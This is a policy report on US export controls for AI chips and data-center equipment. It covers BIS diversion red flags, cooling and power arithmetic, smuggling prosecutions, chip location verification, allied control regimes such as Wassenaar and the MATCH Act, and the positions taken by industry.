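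A person who willfully violates the Export Control Reform Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, or bar a company from exporting.

### Power and cooling as evidence

On May 13, 2025, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists eleven warning signs it expects sellers to notice. Several concern the buyer's history and address, such as a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022 or one that orders a large quantity for delivery to a home. Another is a data center that "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the power, cooling capacity and space to run the servers.

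The guidance also recommends that sellers get a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the site can run this type of server. BIS calls it good practice to visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the statement.

The arithmetic is simple enough for a sales office. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 250 of them draw 2.55 megawatts. Switches and storage might add a tenth, for a total of 2.8 megawatts, and nearly all of it turns into heat. If cooling and other overheads add 30 percent, the site needs about 3.6 megawatts from the grid. Suppose the operator in Johor gives these figures for its hall:

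| | The order needs | The site has |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | 3.6 MW | 4 MW |
| Cooling | 2.8 MW | 1.5 MW |
| Air-cooled racks, two servers in each | 125 | 60 |

The grid connection is adequate, but the cooling would support only 133 of the servers and the racks would hold only 120. If other customers already use 1 megawatt of the cooling, the remainder would support only 44. The seller should ask where the rest of the servers are going. The answer may be innocent, such as a second hall that opens in the spring, and the operator could document it with a building permit, a utility contract or an order for chillers.

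BIS also tells exporters to evaluate whether a data center could run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because the operator of such a site could rent a great deal of computing power to Chinese AI developers. Ten megawatts is enough for about 980 such servers, or 7,800 H200s. That is roughly ten times the amount BIS now treats as "significant" under the November 2026 rule, so a seller who looked only at sites above 10 megawatts would miss many that the newer rule covers.

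The guidance is not a regulation. According to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, skipping the recommended steps doesn't itself violate the EAR, but BIS could treat the omission as willful avoidance of the facts and conclude that the seller had reason to know of a violation. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) expected BIS to use the guidance as groundwork for such cases.

Adequate cooling proves only that the servers could run at the site. A buyer with a suitable data center can still send them elsewhere.

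### Three diversion cases

The largest case involves people linked to the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction and provided false documents naming itself as the end user. The department also alleges that at least $510 million of these servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

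The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. According to the indictment, its auditors were shown non-working replicas in a warehouse, and the conspirators later used some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive when it announced the case. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

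Another case began with purchases inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Prosecutors charged two other men, whose cases were pending when the department announced the operation in December 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. The Wire China reports that he bought thousands of the chips from the computer maker Lenovo. Lenovo needed no license to sell to a buyer in Texas, which is presumably why BIS's warning signs cover domestic customers too.

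In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade, a California computer dealer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced charges over servers sent to China. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that the shipments allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies do not usually pay for the goods they carry, and one that does resembles one of BIS's warning signs, a recipient whose ordinary business does not require AI servers. Lui has not yet gone to trial.

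One of Lui's alleged orders was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, the $2.5 billion of purchases in the Supermicro-linked case would be about 8,900 servers, which would give off about 90 megawatts of heat. Newer servers cost more but also run hotter, so the total heat would be similar. A company with that many servers needs a very large data center, which it can't hide or build quickly. The buyer would therefore have found it much harder to satisfy a request to see the cooling plant than a request to see the servers. But the indictment describes insiders who worked to get the sales approved, so the request would have had to come from a compliance team, an outside auditor or BIS.

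### What BIS has to work with

BIS is a small agency for this job. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The 2026 budget is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro-linked case alone. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) also contrasts the sums in the smuggling cases with the agency's budget. In 2024, BIS had about 600 employees to write and enforce the rules and process licenses for all dual-use goods.

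The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only about a dozen export control officers working abroad. In 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. BIS made about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2023, a record at the time, but those covered everything it licenses, including aircraft parts and machine tools.

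Money isn't the only constraint on enforcement. Adding a known broker to the Entity List costs much less than inspecting a warehouse, but Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that new additions were on track to be the fewest in a decade. He also said BIS appeared to have listed nobody in response to the evidence of smuggling through Southeast Asia.

In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who give BIS credible information about illegal exports, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). An employee who has seen the real shipping papers could save investigators months of work.

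### How much gets through

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. CNAS used press reports and other public evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts and company records, that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. Feith cites an estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 but doesn't explain how the analysts reached it.

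Another method starts from the number of chips produced and subtracts those with known owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this with Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company and attributed another 1.1 million to China, which left 3.4 million with a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of those, leaving about a million untraced. That is an upper limit on the number of chips that could be hidden worldwide, and most of them may belong to law-abiding companies that don't publish their purchases.

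The prosecutions account for a modest share of each of these totals. At $281,000 a server, the three cases come to at most about 84,000 GPUs, if every server and chip reached China. That is 13 percent of Feith's median, or 29 percent of the low estimate. Either most smugglers have escaped prosecution so far or the median is too high. Court records can't yet show which, because cases take a year or more to become public.

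### Checking a site from outside

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls include no technical means of confirming where a chip is or what it does after the sale. On-site inspections can fill part of that gap. In a good inspection, inspectors arrive unannounced, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, and switch on a sample of the servers, since a replica can't run a program. However, a foreign government can refuse entry, and a single visit shows only where the servers were that day.

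Analysts can look for cooling equipment in satellite images without anyone's permission, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. This works well for large sites but poorly for small ones.

| Site's power | Approximate size in H100s | Typical outdoor cooling | Can analysts recognize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | With difficulty |
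| 0.1 MW | 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. A 10-megawatt data center may occupy only 2,000 square meters, but a cooling tower would make it stand out, because just 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. In the test they rely on, a computer program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. That was a single test with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, a cluster about a tenth of the size that satellites reliably reveal can exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule.

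Infrared images can help show that a building is giving off heat. Neither kind of image shows whose chips are inside. A data center full of smuggled H200s can have the same cooling towers as one full of Huawei processors, so a satellite analyst can find a Chinese data center without learning whether anyone broke American law. The images are more useful outside China, for checking that a buyer's data center exists and is running.

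Electricity records help answer the same question. Running at full load, the 250 servers in Johor would use about 2,000 megawatt-hours a month, including their network and storage. A bill for a tenth of that would suggest that most of them were idle or somewhere else. But the utility has to cooperate, and Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial models can produce power profiles similar to AI's. He adds that nobody has published error rates for detecting AI training from power use alone. Combining power data with network and processor activity works better. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though the operators were cooperating and nobody was trying to disguise the work.

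### Asking the chip where it is

A chip can also help to verify its own location. A trusted computer sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The delay sets a limit on the distance between them, because a signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so

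5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km.

An H200 that responds to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, because mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so the method is more reliable for showing that a chip is in a permitted place than for proving that it is not. It also fails if someone extracts the key, and it can't locate a chip that its owner keeps offline. BIS could still use a long period without responses to decide which buyers to visit.

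The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on covered chip products that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad. The requirement would apparently not apply to a chip already installed overseas until its owner moved or transferred it.

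The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to Commerce. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals among the options. These differ greatly in strength. A written attestation would have added little in the Supermicro-linked case, where the alleged scheme already relied on false documents. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, wants inspections to be random or at very short notice because "periodic" ones could give a buyer time to prepare, and the replicas in the warehouse suggest that her concern is reasonable.

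The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Both statements could be true, because measuring a delay is easy but it is hard to protect millions of secret keys against a determined government.

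The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released a text of the bill with new chip-tracking requirements, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) identifies the act as one of three export-control measures in the bill. The House had not yet voted when the text was released, so chip tracking was still a proposal.

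### Why a pump is harder to follow than a server

Nearly all of these methods depend on identifying the server. Its chassis and GPUs have serial numbers, one manufacturer knows the original buyer, and the owner may come back for repairs or software updates. A license application also lists a named user, a quantity and an address, which inspectors can compare with what they find.

An ordinary pump may have a serial number, but the manufacturer usually sells it through distributors and never learns who installed it. Shipping the pump to China requires no license, so BIS has no end-user statement to check. The pump never connects to the internet, and dealers can lawfully resell it several times. Copper cable and steel racks often have only a product code, and the batch number on a drum of coolant can't be used to trace the coolant once someone has poured it into a tank.

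Some large or custom-built equipment is easier to trace. Manufacturers build large transformers to order over many months, and big chillers often come with service contracts, so the suppliers know where the equipment is installed. If BIS controlled cooling or power equipment, it would have the best chance of enforcing the rule on machines like these. Even without a new license requirement, BIS could ask server buyers for sales records showing that they have ordered enough cooling for the servers they want.

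## Getting allied governments to apply the same controls

If BIS required a license to ship large chillers to China, American makers such as Carrier and Trane would lose sales there, and Japan's Daikin or Germany's Stulz could make those sales instead. This is called backfilling, when a supplier in a country without the restriction replaces one that is restricted. Backfilling is a limited problem for advanced chips because American companies design nearly all of the best ones, and the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to many chips that foreign factories make with American tools. For cooling, power and much network equipment, the United States would need other governments to impose controls too.

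### Who would have to agree

The table lists some of the largest suppliers based outside the United States and China.

| Equipment | Suppliers | American technology inside |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | Daikin, Mitsubishi Electric (Japan); Stulz (Germany); LG (South Korea) | Little beyond the electronic controls |
| Pumps and heat exchangers | Grundfos, Danfoss (Denmark); Wilo (Germany); Alfa Laval (Sweden) | Little |
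| Cold plates and coolant distribution units | Delta Electronics, Asia Vital Components, Auras (Taiwan) | Little |
| Transformers and switchgear | Siemens Energy (Germany); Schneider Electric (France); ABB, Hitachi Energy (Switzerland); HD Hyundai Electric, Hyosung (South Korea) | Little |
| Power supplies and backup power | Schneider Electric; Delta Electronics, Lite-On (Taiwan) | Some chips |
| Switches and optical networks | Nokia (Finland); Accton (Taiwan) | Often the main switch chip |
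| Optical fiber | Sumitomo Electric, Fujikura (Japan); Prysmian (Italy) | Little |

A foreign-made machine can fall outside US export controls even when it contains many American parts. Suppose a German company sells a $500,000 chiller with $300,000 of American compressors and valves, all classified as EAR99. Those parts don't need a license for an ordinary commercial buyer in China, so they count as zero controlled content under the *de minimis* test, even though they make up 60 percent of the chiller's value.

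The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could reach such machines through their electronics. Its 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, extended US controls to certain foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chip. The rule also counts chips made on American machines as American, so Allen and Goldston (2025) conclude in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that effectively every chip qualifies. A similar rule for data centers would cover nearly any chiller with a control board, but not a plain pump, busbar or cold plate. The United States would also be asking Denmark or Japan to accept that one small chip puts a whole cooling system under American law.

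Foreign companies' production inside China is another gap that allied controls would only partly close. Grundfos, Schneider Electric, ABB and Daikin have factories there. A Danish export control wouldn't stop Grundfos's Chinese factories from delivering pumps to a data center in Shanghai, though a control on technology could keep newer designs out of those factories.

### CoCom and the cable across the Soviet Union

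The Western allies once had a body that could prevent backfilling, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950 without a treaty. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods, and any member could veto another's sale of the more sensitive items to the Soviet bloc.

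In June 1990, the US government rejected a proposal for a fiber-optic cable across the Soviet Union that would link Europe with Japan. U S West, an American regional phone company, led the project, with partners from several CoCom countries, including Denmark, Japan and West Germany. The cable would have given the Soviet military fast and reliable communications. It would also have made Soviet communications harder to intercept, because intelligence agencies can pick up microwave signals from a distance but need physical access to tap a fiber.

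That same month, CoCom's members agreed to drop 30 of the 116 categories on their industrial list and eased the controls on computers and machine tools. The United States still insisted on strict limits for fast fiber-optic systems, while West Germany and others wanted to sell modern telephone networks to Eastern Europe. The American veto delayed the cable by a few years, and it was then built in sections. A link between Denmark and Russia opened in 1993, and another joined Russia to Japan and South Korea in 1995.

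CoCom dissolved in March 1994. That spring the United States let exporters ship most telecommunications equipment to civilian buyers in China without individual licenses. In 1996 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, examined license-free sales of fast fiber-optic equipment to a joint venture whose Chinese partner had military ties.

CoCom could keep fiber-optic systems from the Soviet bloc because its members made nearly all of the good ones and broadly agreed about the Soviet threat. When that agreement weakened, commercial pressure to relax the controls soon followed. Members of a revived CoCom would not dominate the supply of much data-center equipment, because China is a leading supplier of optical modules, transformers and batteries.

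### Russia's vote in Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and now has 42 members. Russia was a founding member, and China has never joined. Members agree on common control lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, and none can veto another's sale. The founding document says the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states.

Adding an item requires consensus, and members usually have only one opportunity a year. Allen and Goldston estimate that the whole process takes up to three years even under favorable conditions. Conditions have seldom been favorable since the invasion of Ukraine. Allen and Goldston quote a European Commission paper in which officials complained that Russia had "blocked the adoption of important controls on emerging technologies."

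A proposal to control large coolant distribution units would need approval from Russia, which is trying to buy Western data-center equipment. Russia could also block changes that loosen the control lists. If it refused to raise the performance limit for computers, the limit would gradually cover more ordinary servers, as it did before earlier increases.

### Matching lists without Russia

Like-minded governments have responded by putting the same items on their national lists, an approach some call "Wassenaar minus one." The United States did so in September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added entries for quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and 3D printing of metal parts. It imposed a worldwide license requirement on these items and created License Exception IEC (Implemented Export Controls) for countries with equivalent rules.

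BIS keeps a table on its website that matches items with eligible countries. If the table lists Japan for 3A901, which covers certain quantum components, an American company can ship them to Japan without a license. If Japan had not adopted the control, the company would have to apply for one. Japan, Britain, France and Germany were among the first eligible countries. BIS already presumes approval of license applications for a group of close partners, so the exception mainly saves their companies paperwork and time.

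Japan added more chip and quantum items to its list in 2025. In September 2025, the European Commission added quantum computers, chipmaking tools and some advanced computing chips to the EU's common list, including items that Wassenaar members had not agreed to control. The Commission had earlier said it lacked the legal means to adopt uniform controls of its own. None of these additions covered chillers, transformers or ordinary data-center switches.

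The same method could work for high-end switches. Governments could agree on a bandwidth threshold well above what hospitals and phone companies need, add switches above it to their national control lists, and exempt trade among themselves. Finland and Taiwan would have to join early.

### What allied law allows

The largest legal difference is in controls on sales to named buyers. An American company needs a license to sell Huawei any pump, because Huawei is on the US Entity List. A Danish company usually doesn't need a license to sell Huawei a similar Danish-made pump, because the EU has no such list.

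| Government | Can it list goods that Wassenaar doesn't? | Can it restrict a named buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, as in 2025, and member states can add their own | Only through sanctions, which need unanimity |
| Netherlands | Yes, under the EU regulation | It has no list of restricted buyers, but can refuse a license for listed goods |
| Japan | Yes, under a 1949 trade law | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
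| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but its powers are narrower than those behind the Entity List |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, including Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Yes, as in April 2024 | Through sanctions, or by notifying an exporter of a military end use |

The Dutch controls on chipmaking tools use Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted dual-use goods for reasons of public security or human rights. A member state could try the same for large chillers. But the Dutch controls apply to exports to any country, so under similar chiller controls, a manufacturer would need permission to ship to a hospital in Brazil as well as a data center in China, unless the government also issued a general license for harmless trade.

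Member states also issue the licenses. The EU can require them to examine applications, but they can still approve every one. If the Netherlands refused to license a chiller and Italy approved a comparable one, the Chinese buyer could purchase the Italian chiller instead.

For unlisted goods, allied governments mostly rely on catch-all controls, which apply when an exporter knows of a dangerous use or the government warns of one. The EU's version covers weapons of mass destruction, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and cyber-surveillance. The EU's arms embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, and not all member states treat it as enough to trigger the military provision. Britain extended its military end-use control to China in 2022, but the control applies only when the government notifies the exporter. In October 2025 Japan began requiring exporters to check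 more unlisted goods for use in conventional weapons. Equipment for a commercial AI data center would seldom trigger any of these controls.

American law also covers services more broadly than allied law does. Allen and Goldston found that no allied government they studied used export controls to stop its citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, though Taiwan and South Korea restrict some of this work under other laws. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to service machines in Chinese chip factories, even models they can no longer sell there.

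Without extraterritorial rules, companies can also avoid controls by moving production. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licenses for three chip-industry chemicals going to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their Korean subsidiaries. Makers of pumps and transformers could do the same in China, where many already have plants.

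Still, the Netherlands and Japan controlled chipmaking tools with laws they already had, so weak legal powers don't fully explain the gap. Governments also have to be willing to use the powers they have.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to allied tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

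The sponsors of the MATCH Act object that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their competitors. Senator Pete Ricketts also argues that Chinese buyers can easily use front companies to get around restrictions on named companies (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). The bill's main target is ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines to China, and the Netherlands has restricted some older ones since 2023. The bill would cover more of the older models and tighten the rules on servicing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

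In late 2026, supporters attached the measure to the annual defense bill. Senator Ruben Gallego said the measure was too broad and might have to wait until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But the negotiated text released on December 8 includes it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report based on other outlets. A day later, Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry* cautioned that Congress might not pass it or President Trump might veto it.

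The MATCH Act doesn't cover chillers, transformers or switches, and its threat wouldn't work well for most of that equipment. ASML can't easily replace its American components, which include light sources from a plant in San Diego, but a Danish pump maker could find another supplier for its valves. The threat would work better against companies that build switches around American chips.

### Penalties and bargains

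In November 2026, BIS threatened import restrictions and lower export-control status, which put pressure on the governments of countries that host data centers. A country's status affects which license exceptions its buyers can use, so a demotion could disrupt shipments of ordinary technology as well as AI servers. That gives Malaysia or Singapore a reason to police its own operators, but no reason to control pumps or cables.

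Washington has offered the Gulf states access to U.S. technology in return for cooperation. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to invest in American data centers and to align its national-security rules more closely with U.S. rules, including protections against diversion. That November, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each allocation would fill about 490 racks and draw roughly 58 megawatts. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership the same month, and the UAE gained wider license-free access in July 2026.

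These bargains can affect equipment that no control list covers. G42's chief executive said in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its relationships with American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following year. But the Gulf states needed American permission to get chips, and Washington has less to offer Germany and Japan, which generally don't need it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given Washington more bargaining power over the EU members outside its top tier, but the Trump administration abandoned it.

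### How other governments responded

The Dutch government has openly opposed the MATCH Act. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen criticized the bill during a visit to Beijing, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress.

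The Netherlands has a lot at stake because China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. Germany also has a stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with key components.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed." He also said there was "no leakage" from Europe's controls. That may be true of the items Europe restricts, but the American complaint is mostly about sales and services that Europe still allows. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins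 EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels was also considering how to respond if the bill passed.

Governments in Southeast Asia have been more careful. Singapore's government, while reviewing the November rule, said it doesn't "condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent" other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Malaysia told its data centers to comply with US chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

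Malaysia has much to lose by resisting. It attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes projects that depend on Chinese demand as at risk. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data-center business, fell as much as 19 percent in one day after BIS issued the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Malaysia depends on American chips for the industry it is trying to build, and it lacks the support of a bloc like the EU, which backs the Netherlands when it lobbies Congress.

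### The case for acting alone first

Negotiations take time, and buyers use it to stock up before controls take effect. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls on chipmaking tools in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. A Financial Times analysis cited by Allen and Goldston found that China imported $5 billion of these tools in June and July 2023, up 72 percent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

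American action has also prompted allies to act before. The United States imposed controls in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan announced theirs within six months. In December 2024 BIS exempted both countries from its extended rule on foreign-made tools. South Korea received no exemption, but might receive one if it adopted equivalent controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that a deadline in law would make the threat credible, because allies could no longer expect Washington to keep postponing action.

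But pressure may not fully explain that cooperation. In 2019 American officials reportedly persuaded the Dutch to restrict ASML's most advanced machines by showing them classified intelligence. The next year, the Dutch defense ministry concluded in a memo that continued exports would raise the chance of a NATO country facing advanced weapons. The Dutch thus had their own security reasons for restricting the machines, but nobody has made a similar case for restricting heat exchangers.

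### The case for acting only together

A dispute over power equipment shows how unilateral pressure can fail. In June 1982 the United States extended its controls to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees that were supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The equipment included turbines that European companies built with General Electric technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and West Germany and Italy also backed their manufacturers. President Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

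Allies can also doubt that Washington will keep to its own policy. The Centre for European Reform notes that President Trump let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China again in return for a 25 percent fee. A Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should stop servicing old machines in China while Nvidia sells advanced chips there. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. He has an obvious commercial interest, but his argument applies even more strongly to cooling and power equipment, most of which China can already make.

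An agreement with allies is possible, though it would probably be narrower than Washington wants. The Centre for European Reform thinks Europe has become more united and more wary of China. It urges Europe to seek a deal but reject the MATCH Act's methods. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* is more skeptical and calls aligning allied systems "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous."

Whether the United States should act first or bring in allies first depends on the equipment. For the fastest switches, it could reasonably act first, because foreign manufacturers often need American chips and could not replace American supply immediately. It would then have some time to bring in Finland and Taiwan before Huawei and other Chinese suppliers caught up. If it controlled chillers or transformers, American companies would immediately start losing sales to Japanese, Korean and European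 companies. If those companies' governments joined the controls, much of the business would go to Chinese manufacturers instead.

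## What equipment makers and data-center operators want

Data-center suppliers and operators rarely want the same export controls. A rule that costs a chip designer billions of dollars can leave more chips for American cloud companies to buy. Makers of pumps and transformers have had little need to take a position, because few of the rules affect their sales to China.

### Chip designers and server makers

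Nvidia has the most to lose. It reported selling $17.1 billion of products to China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, 13 percent of its revenue. After the U.S. government began requiring licenses to export the H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. It told investors it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent.

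A control on cooling or power equipment would hurt Nvidia only if it kept Chinese customers from installing the chips they are legally allowed to buy. Stricter customer checks could cost Nvidia more. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips with a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

Smaller chip designers may have trouble getting their chips made. Factories that make or package certain advanced logic chips must presume that these are AI chips subject to the strictest controls, unless the designer has approved status or the factory can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A start-up in Singapore could therefore struggle to get a network chip made, while an approved American competitor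 would not.

Server makers keep much less of each sale as profit than chip designers do. Supermicro's gross margin was about 11 percent in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, compared with about 75 percent for Nvidia in fiscal 2025. At Supermicro's margin, the Johor order described earlier, 250 servers at $281,000 each, would bring in about $70 million in revenue and about $7.7 million in gross profit. A $50,000 site visit by an independent auditor would take less than 1 percent of that profit. Checking a large order costs a server maker far less than turning it down, so it has more reason to want a quick answer from the government than fewer checks.

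### Suppliers of networks, cooling and power

American makers of complete switches have few sales left to lose in China. Cisco's chief executive said in 2019 that Chinese state-owned companies no longer invited it to bid, and China accounted for less than 3 percent of its revenue. Broadcom, which makes many of the fastest switch chips, is more exposed. It reported that about a fifth of its revenue in fiscal 2024 came from products shipped to China, though manufacturers there install many of its chips in equipment for export.

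Marvell makes signal processors for optical modules, and more than 40 percent of its revenue in recent years has come from shipments to customers with operations in China. Many of those customers build modules for American data centers. An export control that kept Marvell's chips out of Chinese module factories would therefore raise costs for Microsoft and Google as well as Alibaba.

Cooling and power suppliers could replace some lost Chinese sales quickly. Vertiv, an American company that makes both kinds of equipment, had $9.5 billion of unfilled orders in September 2025, so it could probably sell elsewhere much of what its American factories could no longer ship to China. In the longer term, controls could help its Chinese competitors. Much of Vertiv's Chinese business dates from 2001, when its former owner, Emerson, bought Huawei's power-equipment division for $750 million. Former employees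 of that division founded or led several Chinese companies, including the cooling supplier Envicool. France's Schneider Electric, which has factories in China and calls the country its second-largest market, would lose most from a control that covered those factories.

### Cloud companies and AI developers

Cloud companies buy the hardware and rent it out, so they tend to oppose limits on their foreign data centers and support limits on rival buyers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas but keep its security standards. Later that year Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the bill. Congress did not pass it, but the January 2026 conditions for H200 sales included a similar protection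 for American buyers.

Oracle went further than Microsoft. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, wrote in January 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. That figure is implausible, because Nvidia made nearly half its sales in the United States, where the rule placed few limits on buyers.
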